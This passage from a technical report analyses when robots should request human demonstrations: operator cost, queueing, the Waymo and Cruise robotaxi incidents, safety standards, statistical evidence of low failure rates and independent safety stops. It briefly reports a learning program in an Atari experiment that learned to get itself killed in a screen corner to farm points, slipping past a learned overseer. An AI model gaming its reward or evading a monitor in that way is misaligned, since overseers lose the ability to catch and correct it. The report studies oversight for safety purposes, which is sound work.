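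Estimates in money vary much more. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) puts the labour for one usable hour of teleoperated data at about $290 in North America, or between $190 and $520 depending on the assumptions. The researchers calculated this with an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, so it is a rough estimate, not a record of what anyone paid. For China, they obtained a quote of about $117 per hour. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 per hour of the operator's work, rather than per hour of usable data. If a recorded hour takes 4.3 person-hours, as it did with the two-person team, the labour comes to about $31 per recorded hour, about a ninth of the North American estimate.

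A dangerous robot should ask for demonstrations more often where labour is cheaper. If the workshop's demonstration yields two minutes of usable data, it would cost about $9.70 at the North American rate and $3.90 at the Chinese one. If a collision counts as a loss of $970,000 in both places, asking breaks even when the probability of a collision is one in 100,000 at the higher rate and about one in 250,000 at the lower one.

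These papers compare human labour with automatic ways of producing demonstrations, so their authors have a reason to choose assumptions that make teleoperation look expensive, though *SUN* assumes a low wage, which makes it look cheaper. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, an agent based on a language model operates a simulated robot. The first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average and each further hour $81. *SUN*'s automatic method became cheaper than a human after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations, depending on the task.

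Generating demonstrations automatically takes time to set up. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a real scene in simulation and generates demonstrations there, but the first one took 36 or 95 minutes to produce. The method was faster than teleoperation only beyond 73 or 168 demonstrations. Each generated demonstration was also less useful than a human one, though a large number could make up for that. The method suits a task that the robot will repeat for months, but it is too slow for a robot that has stopped at the workbench and needs one demonstration to continue.

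Another way to save time is to shorten each demonstration. *TANDEM* (2026) treats the operator's time as a fixed budget B and looks for the set of demonstrations that gives the highest average success rate, subject to

c(τ₁) + c(τ₂) + … ≤ B

where c(τ) is the teleoperation time that demonstration τ takes. A planning program carries out the steps it can already do, and the human demonstrates only the others. If 90 seconds of a two-minute demonstration are ordinary driving and 30 seconds are a difficult lift, an hour of the operator's time is enough for 120 demonstrations instead of 30.

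### Watching while nothing happens

These figures leave out the time an operator spends watching a robot that turns out not to need help. The classic measurement of this time comes from the Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which a human overseer blocked catastrophic actions for the first 4.5 hours of a slowed-down game. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

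There were no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, the rate fell from one death every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learning programs, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the catastrophe, so they did not have to spend hours watching again for each new program.

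Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time C as the time per label multiplied by the number of labels:

C = t_human × N_all = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the average time the human needs to judge one frame, and N_all is the number of frames. The second version writes N_all as N_cat × ρ, where N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs and ρ is the number of frames the human must watch to see one such example. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

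The human only had to watch for a short time because the untrained program attempted the catastrophe so often. Once it had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting the 120 examples used to teach the Blocker to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 9.6 million seconds (0.8 seconds per frame × 100,000 frames × 120 examples). That is about 110 days of watching without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

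Other games would take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and a learning program of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to watch all those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching.

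In the workshop too, an operator has to watch a safer robot for longer to see the same number of dangerous cases. If one task in 1,000 is dangerous, seeing 120 dangerous cases takes about 120 days. If the robot becomes ten times safer, it takes about 1,200 days.

Later methods have reduced some of this human work. Gates such as ThriftyDAgger's let the operator do other things until the robot calls, so she has fewer frames to judge. Saunders and colleagues had proposed this, on the condition that the gate never miss a new kind of catastrophe, but the fabric and driving experiments showed that gates do miss cases. Methods that generate demonstrations have reduced the human time per demonstration, but they don't shorten the wait for rare dangers to occur on a real machine.

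### Interruptions

A call also takes time that doesn't appear in the recording. The operator has to stop what she is doing, work out which robot is calling and why, and then return to her own work. Suppose this takes 30 seconds per call. Ten demonstrations of 20 seconds each would take 230 seconds of her time if the robot asked for them together, but 500 seconds if it asked ten separate times.

The moments around a handover can also produce poor data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pools data from many robots, trains on a stretch of movement from a takeover, typically one second long, only if a human supplied every action in it. The researchers wanted to reduce the influence of hesitation and sudden adjustments as control passes from the policy to the human.

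*Attune* (2026) reports that little guidance exists on how robots should attract or release an operator's attention. The researchers recorded the eye movements of people watching several robots and asked them afterwards what had drawn their gaze. The patterns varied between people, so a signal that one operator notices at once may work less well for another.

### One operator, many robots

A company can spread the cost of an operator over several robots, provided that they don't all need her at once. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied fleets in which N robots share one policy and M operators help them, one robot at a time. When an operator helps one robot, her actions become training data for all of them. The researchers measure the fleet by its *return on human effort*:

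return = (M / N) · R / (1 + H)

where R is the total reward that the robots earn and H the total time that humans spend helping. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and H was in hundreds of time steps.

Suppose one operator spends 1,900 steps helping ten robots, which complete 1,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 20 = 5. If the robots asked less often, so that she spent 900 steps helping them, and they completed only 800 tasks, the return would still rise to 8. Damage affects the return only if it stops a robot from completing tasks or takes up an operator's time. Hoque and colleagues note that a designer could choose a different objective for safety-critical work, such as minimising the number of failures.

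To allocate operators, their system gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends a free operator to the robot with the highest score. She must stay for a minimum time, which prevents her from being switched back and forth. Their best method ranks robots in this order:

1. Robots that have failed and cannot continue until a human resets them.
2. Robots that are uncertain, because the spread of their networks' outputs is large.
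3. Robots that are likely to fail soon.

At first, the method leaves failed robots idle so that operators can spend their time on demonstrations. While the policy is still poor, a robot would probably fail again after a reset.

The researchers simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors on three tasks: a walking humanoid, a four-legged robot and a hand turning a cube. The method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. It needed fewer resets on the two walking tasks but more on the cube task, perhaps because each reset gave a weak policy another chance to drop the cube. In a physical test, four robot arms pushed blocks with help from two people, and the method was only slightly better. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the robot can be uncertain when it needs no help.

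These ratios of ten or two robots per operator do not show how many robots a person can supervise, because the ten simulated supervisors were trained programs. The model also assumes that an operator switches between robots instantly and always understands the situation. Hoque and colleagues also describe work by Swamy and colleagues in which a program learned one person's priorities while she supervised four robots, then used them to help her supervise twelve.

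For the workshop, a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If each robot calls once every 40 minutes on average and each call takes two minutes, 20 robots would keep the operator busy all the time. Well before that, the robots start to wait for her. If calls arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of

u · s / (2 · (1 − u))

where s is the length of a call and u the share of her time that calls take up.

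| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 16 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 19 minutes |

The formula somewhat overstates the wait in a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't call again. But each added robot still lengthens the average wait by more than the one before it. Going from 10 to 16 robots adds three minutes, and going from 18 to 19 adds ten.

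### When requests arrive together

Calls for help are not always random, because one event can confuse every robot in the building. If all ten robots call at once, the last one waits 18 minutes and the average wait is nine minutes, even though the operator is busy only half the time on an ordinary day. The order in which she helps them then matters a great deal.

Suppose a stack of pallets falls across the main aisle and four robots call within seconds, in the order A, B, C, D. Each call takes two minutes.

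| Robot | Situation | Loss per minute of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parked in a side bay | 0.05 units |
| B | Blocking an aisle, with other robots behind it | 0.3 units |
| C | Parked in another bay | 0.05 units |
| D | Holding a drum next to someone at work | 2 units |

The figure for D assumes a one-in-50,000 chance per minute of an accident that counts as a loss of 100,000 units. If the operator answers the calls in the order they arrived, D waits six minutes and loses 12 units, and the total loss is 12.8. If she starts with D and then helps B, A and C, the total is 1.1.

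When only the human can answer the agents' questions, every answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work meanwhile, the best order is from the most urgent question (the one with the highest weight) to the least urgent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes this as a standard result in scheduling. If the answers take different amounts of time, each question's weight should be divided by the time its answer takes, so a quick answer can go ahead of a slightly more urgent one. The paper mainly studies software agents that can also look for the answer themselves while they wait, which makes the best order harder to find.

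*Fleet-DAgger* instead ranks failed robots above robots at risk. If B had failed and needed a reset, the operator would go to B before D, D would wait two minutes, and the total loss would be 4.5 units. This order makes sense if the aim is to keep a fleet productive and failures harm only the robots. If the robots can injure people, the ranking should put the risk during the wait first.

A robot that asks for help also needs a default action for when nobody answers. In *Fleet-DAgger*, a robot that gets no operator continues with its own policy unless it has already failed. An unanswered request then has the same result as no request, so even a perfect rule for when to ask can't prevent damage while all the operators are busy.

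### Waiting carries its own risk

The obvious alternative is to stop until help arrives. But a robot that has stopped can block an exit, someone can trip over it, and its grip on a drum can slip. The price of asking therefore has to include the wait:

c + t · (i + r·D) + p_h·D

where c is now the price of the demonstration alone, t the expected wait in minutes, i the loss per minute from idleness, r the chance per minute of causing damage while standing still, D the cost of that damage and p_h the chance that the operator causes it.

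Suppose the workshop robot has a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting the person at the workbench if it drives past, an expected loss of 10 units. If it waits next to the bench, it loses 0.05 units per minute by being idle and has a one-in-100,000 chance per minute of causing an accident, which adds an expected loss of 1 unit per minute. If the operator never makes mistakes and arrives after five minutes, asking has an expected loss of 6.25 units, so the robot should wait. If she takes ten minutes, the expected loss of asking rises to 11.5 units, and driving past looks better.

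The robot has a third option, which is to reverse into a side bay where it endangers nobody. If that manoeuvre has a one-in-200,000 chance of a collision, it adds 0.5 units, and a ten-minute wait in the bay adds another 0.5. With the demonstration itself, the total is 2 units. For D, putting the drum down would have a similar effect. A designer can therefore often gain more by giving the robot a good place to wait than by hiring another operator, but the robot has to be able to get there safely.

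### Two robotaxi cases

Waiting and moving out of the way can both go wrong for robotaxis. In the two cases below, neither of which involved a demonstration, cars asked remote staff to confirm a decision in one, and a car made an automatic manoeuvre in the other.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the delayed responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo doesn't report how many requests the cars made or how long the delays lasted. If the cars had asked at only one signal in 50, the power cut would still have caused more than 140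 requests.

The stopped cars also created a hazard for others. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymos were blocking some emergency vehicles and called the company's chief executive to have them removed. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which they may fail to do if they treat each request separately.

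Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This addresses the shared cause of the requests, which adding an operator or two would not have done. Humans will also check fewer crossings, so the safety of the remedy depends on how well the cars handle dark signals alone.

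The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023 went wrong in the opposite way. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. It gives this sequence, timed from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian:

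| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The car registers a fault in its wheel movements and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal impact. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, it failed to recognise its position as a place to stop. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving software. In it, the company explains that the pull-over was meant to minimise safety risks and disruption after a collision. According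 to Cruise, updated software would have kept the car still.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the investigation's timelines and finds that remote staff connected to the Cruise robotaxi within five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. It had stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, so no human could have intervened in time. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help after a collision is justified even if it holds up traffic. He also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so soon.

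The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable, stopped condition, which may not be the one with the least risk. Stopping in the lane may be safer than pulling over if a person is under the car, but more dangerous if an ambulance is behind it. A rule to always stop in the lane or always pull over will therefore sometimes be wrong, and a collision is a reason to doubt the robot's perception of the scene.

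### How long a takeover takes

Before a human can help, the operator has to notice the call, connect to the robot, understand what is happening and then act. Saunders and colleagues' 0.8 seconds per frame covers only the judgement of someone who was already watching a simple, slowed-down game. They assume no human could respond in less than about 0.1 seconds. The five seconds in the Cruise case is an upper limit on the time to connect, and the video the staff saw was slightly delayed. Neither the 0.8 seconds nor the five seconds covers a complete takeover of a robot.

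Even these partial delays are long for a moving machine. At 1 metre per second, the workshop robot travels 80 centimetres in 0.8 seconds and 5 metres in five seconds. If the operator needs five seconds to connect, another five to understand the scene and one to act, the robot would travel 11 metres before she could affect it, and few gates can detect danger that far ahead.

The robot should therefore normally stop before calling the operator. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it stops after one second and half a metre, so the gate needs to give only that much warning. Once the robot has stopped, a slow operator mainly makes it wait longer. A robot that cannot stop safely needs a backup policy that keeps it safe for at least as long as the slowest likely takeover, including the time the operator may spend on other calls.

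### Operator mistakes

An operator who arrives in time can still make a mistake. Saunders and colleagues again provide the clearest measurement. An early version of their Road Runner Blocker worked at first, but after 16 million frames the learning program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which let it repeat an easy level for more points. The Blocker did not detect this, perhaps because that corner looked so different from the rest of the screen.

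The researchers then spent 20 minutes checking and correcting the human's labels on the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on, compared with the 4.5 hours the human had spent watching. When they retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A few careless decisions had therefore led to about 20 times as many deaths, long after the human had stopped watching. This is a single case from a video game, but a robot that learns from demonstrations can repeat its operator's mistakes in the same way.

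People can also misjudge a scene they have watched. Koopman reports that in the Cruise case, one remote staff member saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard the bumps. Based on the remote staff's reports, Cruise still classified the accident as minor at first, and raised it to the most serious level only about two hours after the impact. If the car had waited for the remote staff's advice, they might have kept it still, but the record does not prove this.

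Errors of this kind set a floor under the risk that a robot can achieve by asking. Suppose again that the workshop robot would hit someone on one task in 1,000 if it never asked. Let g be the share of those tasks in which the gate calls, a the share of calls that the operator answers in time, and h the chance that she fails to prevent the collision even then. The chance of a collision per task is

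0.001 × (1 − g · a · (1 − h))

| Gate calls (g) | Operator in time (a) | Operator fails (h) | Chance of a collision per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 99% | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 1 in 34,000 |
| 99% | 95% | 1% | 1 in 15,000 |

Even with a perfect gate and no delay, an operator who fails in 1% of dangerous cases raises the risk to the full allowed level of one in 100,000. Improving the gate cannot bring the risk below that level. The theoretical guarantees have the same limit because they compare the robot only with its operator. If the operator has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone on each task, a robot that matches her still has a 63% chance of hitting someone at least once in a million tasks.

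Unnecessary calls for help can even add risk. On a routine route, the robot may have a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, while an operator steering it remotely over delayed video may have a one-in-200,000 chance. Each false alarm on that route then makes a collision five times as likely and wastes the operator's time.

A second person who checks the first can reduce the risk that remains when the robot asks for help, provided they don't make the same mistakes. If each independently misses 1% of dangers, both miss only one in 10,000. But two people watching the same video can't see what it leaves out, and the second check makes the robot wait longer. Limits on speed and force also help, because they make a collision less severe even when the operator is in control.

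## How much evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Even with a good gate, an operator who responds promptly and a second person checking her work, the workshop robot still has some chance of hitting someone. Machine-safety standards describe how a manufacturer decides whether this remaining risk is low enough. Showing that a robot meets the requirement takes trials, and when the damage is rare and severe, it takes more than most workshops could run. Much of the safety case for a dangerous robot must therefore rest on parts that do not learn.

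### From risk to required reliability

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, treats risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of an injury. It gives no single figure for acceptable risk. Designers identify each hazard, estimate its risk and reduce it until they judge the reduction sufficient. According to *Safety of machinery*, a summary from Germany's standards body, DIN, the standard does not deal with damage to property, so it does not cover the workshop's dropped loads and wrecked machines.

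Other standards apply to particular kinds of robot. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its latest edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Its scope (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and service robots because the public can have access to them. Service robots come under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO listed a replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. The same robot arm could therefore come under ISO 10218 in a workshop and ISO 13482 in a hotel lobby.

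Designers first try to remove a hazard altogether, then add protective measures against what remains. Many of these measures are safety functions, such as a scanner that detects a person and a control that stops the arm. ISO 13849-1 sets out how reliable such a function must be. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, explains how the standard fits into the process of ISO 12100. To find the required reliability, DGUV says, designers answer three questions:

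- Would the injury be irreversible, such as a death or a lost limb, or would it heal?
- Are people in the danger zone often or for long, for example more than once every 15 minutes?
- Could they still avoid the accident, for example because the machine moves slowly?

The answers lead to one of five performance levels, from a to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure, and the last column converts the upper limit into years of continuous operation:

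| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in at least |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

A blow from the loaded workshop arm could kill, and people are near it all day. Its protective stop needs level e if the arm moves too fast for them to get out of the way, but level d is sufficient if they have time to step aside.

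These rates are far stricter than the workshop's break-even probability. A robot that hit someone on one task in 100,000 would do so about once every 100 days. The break-even probability only shows when a demonstration is worth requesting, and managers should not treat it as an acceptable accident rate. It is still a useful target for the calculations below because it is hard to prove that a robot meets even this lenient figure.

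The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will add requirements for machines that learn, applies from 20 January 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A gate that keeps people safe and keeps learning while in use seems to fit this description. It is less clear whether a gate that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes would also fit.

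*The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, describes two further requirements. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after it is sold. The machine must also store data each time its safety software makes a decision.

The standards may not be ready in time. ISO is revising the 2010 version of ISO 12100, and DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026) lists a new draft that was open for comment until 14 September. Certifico, an Italian trade site, warns that the Regulation could start to apply before manufacturers have a general standard they can use to show that they comply.

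### What a clean record proves

Suppose the workshop robot completes n tasks without hitting anyone. If its true chance of a collision is p on every task and the tasks are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

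| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (break-even for a dropped load) | 14 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 (break-even for a collision) | about 300,000 | 300 days |

One collision during the test raises the requirement from 300,000 tasks to about 474,000, and a second raises it to about 630,000. A robot has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true collision rate equals the target of one in 100,000 tasks, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a collision, compared with 74% if its true rate is one in a million.

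Ten robots with the same policy could finish the test in 30 days, but only if their tasks resemble the future work. A more serious problem is that most of the 300,000 tasks are easy. If ten tasks a day take the robot past the workbench, it will have made 3,000 such trips by the end of the test. The upper bound on the risk per trip is then one in 1,000, which is 100 times the target. One robot would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, to lower that bound to one in 100,000.

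Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as evidence of safety, so the log has to record physical contact with people as well as completed deliveries.

### Why a Bayesian estimate looks better

A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates and updates it with the record. With a uniform prior, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first. After n successes and no failures, the probability density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and its mean is

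1/(n + 2)

After 99,998 clean tasks, the mean is one in 100,000. The robot therefore seems to reach the target in 100 days instead of 300.

The two results differ mainly because one is an average and the other is an upper limit. Under the same Bayesian distribution, the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is again about 3/n. After 100 days, the mean meets the target, but the true rate still has a 37% chance of being above the mean.

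The mean is the right figure for the break-even rule, because that rule compares average losses and the mean is the robot's chance of failing on its next task. To assure the person at the workbench that the robot meets a limit, the workshop needs the upper bound instead.

The Bayesian result also depends on the prior, and a record without failures does little to correct a poor one. Rigter and colleagues' framework for sharing attempts between robot and operator starts with a prior of 0.245 successes and 0.0612 failures. With that prior, the mean estimated failure rate would fall to one in 100,000 after about 6,100 tasks without a failure, or six days. They chose these values for a robot that pushes blocks, where optimism does little harm. A manufacturer that used such a prior for a dangerous robot would be assuming most of the safety it had to prove.

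### Demonstrations are not trials

None of these trials can be demonstrations. If the operator passes the workbench 300,000 times without an accident, her record puts an upper limit only on her own collision rate. The trials measure how often the whole system fails only if the robot's own policy is in control, with the gate and the operator in their usual roles.

Training on new demonstrations also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because those trials tested a different policy. Suppose engineers find that the old and new versions behave differently on a share d of tasks. The new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus d, since in the worst case every changed task ends in a collision. If the old version's failure rate had a proven limit of one in 100,000 and the update changes behavior on one task in 1,000, the new limit is 101 in 100,000.

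Most changes are improvements, so the true rate of damage has probably fallen, but the old record isn't proof of that. If the workshop retrains the robot every week, each version completes about 7,000 tasks. Even a week without damage is only enough evidence to show that the rate is below one in 2,300 tasks.

A robot that learns continuously never builds up a long record for any one version. The workshop can save up demonstrations and release new versions less often, so that each builds a longer record, but known weaknesses then take longer to fix. Engineers can also test an update most heavily in the situations where the robot's behaviour has changed. If it has changed only at the workbench, the old record is still good evidence for the usual aisle.

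### When has the robot seen enough?

Demonstrations can still provide evidence that the robot has understood the task. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that stops asking once it is confident of this. It treats the operator's aims as an unknown reward function R*, which assigns a value to each state, and infers from her actions which reward functions are plausible. The demonstrations D are sufficient when

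P(regret(π_robot, R*) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

where ε is the largest acceptable regret and α the required confidence, usually 95%. Trinh and colleagues measure regret on a scale that compares the robot's policy with the best policy and with random behaviour:

regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Here V is the total reward that a policy earns on average. A regret of 0 means that the robot's policy is as good as possible, and a regret of 1 means that it is no better than random.

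The robot cannot calculate its true regret because it does not know the true reward function, R*. Instead, it draws many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, calculates its regret under each and sorts the results. With 100 reward functions and an α of 95%, the method uses the 98th-lowest regret rather than the 95th to allow for the small sample. If that value is at most ε, the robot stops asking for demonstrations.

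In a small grid world, this limit came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. By contrast, Trinh and colleagues calculate that, for a regret of 0.1, one earlier bound requires 1.6 million demonstrations and another 3.7 million.

They also compared the method with two simpler rules in four simulated settings. One rule stops asking for demonstrations when the policy no longer changes, and the other stops when the policy matches demonstrations that the robot has set aside. In the two settings with a limited number of states, the new method needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the set-aside rule and almost always stopped at the right time. The no-change rule needed slightly fewer but was much less accurate, because a policy can stop changing just because several demonstrations in a row show the same thing.

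Eleven people then taught a simulated robot. The table shows the share of states in which they had to demonstrate an action:

| Setting | New method | Policy no longer changes | Policy matches set-aside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |

The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher with the new method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

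When regret is measured relative to a robot that moves at random, a dangerous robot can have low regret and still cause serious damage too often. Suppose the best policy in the workshop causes no loss, and a robot moving at random would hit someone on one task in 100, for an average loss of 1,000 units per task. A policy that hits someone on one task in 10,000 loses an average of 10 units per task, so its regret is 10/1,000, or 0.01. That is well below 0.1, the strictest limit that Trinh and colleagues tested, but the policy's collision probability is ten times the break-even probability. The regret limit, ε, would have to be 0.001 to keep collisions within the break-even probability.

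The method also measures the wrong kind of uncertainty for the detour past the workbench. It measures the robot's uncertainty about what the operator wants, and the calculation of V assumes that the robot can predict the consequences of its actions or learn them separately. A robot could be certain that it must not hit anyone and still not know how far a full drum swings when it turns a corner.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

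If the operator chooses what to demonstrate, she may demonstrate something the robot has already learned. When Trinh and colleagues let the robot request a demonstration from the state with the highest estimated regret, it needed about 13% fewer demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which demonstrations to request and proves a limit on the number of requests.

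The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In each state, the robot compares its planned action with every alternative. The planned action may be at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much, where γ is the factor that discounts each later step. The robot assigns a probability to each of these three cases, then asks for the demonstration that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about them the most.

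The proof has three steps:

1. As long as no policy meets the goal, there is at least one state where the robot has a probability of at least δ/|S| of making a choice that is clearly too costly. |S| is the number of states.
2. The operator would behave differently in that state depending on whether the robot's choice is right or wrong, so watching her there provides at least a minimum amount of information.
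3. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain that minimum only a limited number of times.

The expected number of demonstrations is therefore at most

4h · |A|² · (|A| − 1)³ · |S| / (δ · (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

where |A| is the number of actions, h the initial uncertainty and β a measure of how reliably the operator picks the best action. The limit is finite but extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, a β of 4, a γ of 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

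The method did far better in simulation. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the target of 0.1 for both ε and δ within 50 requests, each for a single action. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, an older method based on the highest estimated regret did about as well. The advantage therefore seems largest when most states don't matter for the task.

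Bajgar and colleagues also show that an earlier method, which asks for demonstrations where the operator's next action is hardest to predict, can fail completely. One of their test worlds has a "jail" that the robot cannot leave and where every action has the same result. The operator acts randomly there, so the earlier method kept asking for demonstrations in the jail and learned nothing useful. The new method learned the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of that world.

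Both methods assume that the operator takes an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of that action followed by the best possible behaviour. She therefore makes large mistakes much less often than small ones. With two actions and a β of 2, she picks the worse one 12% of the time if it is worth 1 unit less, about once in 22,000 times if it is worth 5 units less, and effectively never if it is worth 100,000 units less.

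Real operators sometimes make disastrous mistakes, for example because they have not seen the person behind the drum. Bajgar and colleagues' proof also requires the robot to know β and exactly how the world responds to its actions. Trinh and colleagues tested their method with worse demonstrations than it assumes. It stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were poor. In their study with people, 14% of demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in driving were suboptimal, but nobody could be injured in either task.

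### Learned gates beside the standards

Calibration can tie a gate's threshold to a stated error rate, but the error rates it can support are far higher than those allowed for a certified safety function. Suppose one of the workshop's 1,000 daily tasks is dangerous, the robot works 20 hours a day, and its gate misses 4% of dangerous tasks, which is roughly the best result among the gates described earlier. The gate then misses one dangerous task every 25 days on average, or 0.002 per hour of operation. This is 20 times the limit for level a and 2,000 times the limit for level d.

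The next table shows how rarely the gate would have to miss a danger to match each level, and how many dangerous cases in a row it would have to catch to prove this with 95% confidence:

| Level | Share of dangers the gate may miss | Dangerous cases to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| b | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| c | 1 in 17,000 | 50,000 |
| d | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
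| e | 1 in 500,000 | 1,500,000 |

With one dangerous task a day, the evidence for level a would take four years and the evidence for level d about 400.

Passing such a test would not by itself qualify the gate for a performance level, because the hourly rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. DGUV distinguishes these from systematic failures, which come from errors in the design or the software. A learned gate that fails to detect people in dark clothing has a systematic fault, and it will miss them every time. Engineers control such faults by how they specify, write and test the software. The current edition, ISO (2023), has a new chapter on this, but DGUV notes that it has no specific requirements for AI software.

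### What independent safeguards add

The usual solution is to protect people with a conventional safety function that can override the learned policy. DGUV describes several that engineers can build into the motor controls to a stated performance level. "Safely-limited speed" keeps the motor below a set speed, "safe stop 1" brakes it and then removes its driving force, and "safe torque off" removes that force at once. A laser scanner can trigger a stop when somebody comes too close. None of these depends on the policy's output, and the policy must have no way to switch them off.

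A speed limit makes a collision less severe, and it can also lower the required level from e to d because it gives people time to step aside.

A protective stop reduces the number of dangerous mistakes that reach a person. The chance of a collision per task is roughly

q · m · (u + f)

where q is the share of dangerous tasks, m the share of these that the gate misses, u the share of the remaining dangers that the stop cannot detect or react to in time, and f the chance that the stop has broken down. At level d, with a check every day, f is at most about 0.00002, so u matters far more. With one dangerous task in 1,000, the results are:

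| Gate misses (m) | Stop cannot prevent (u) | Chance of a collision per task |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% (no protective stop) | 1 in 25,000 |
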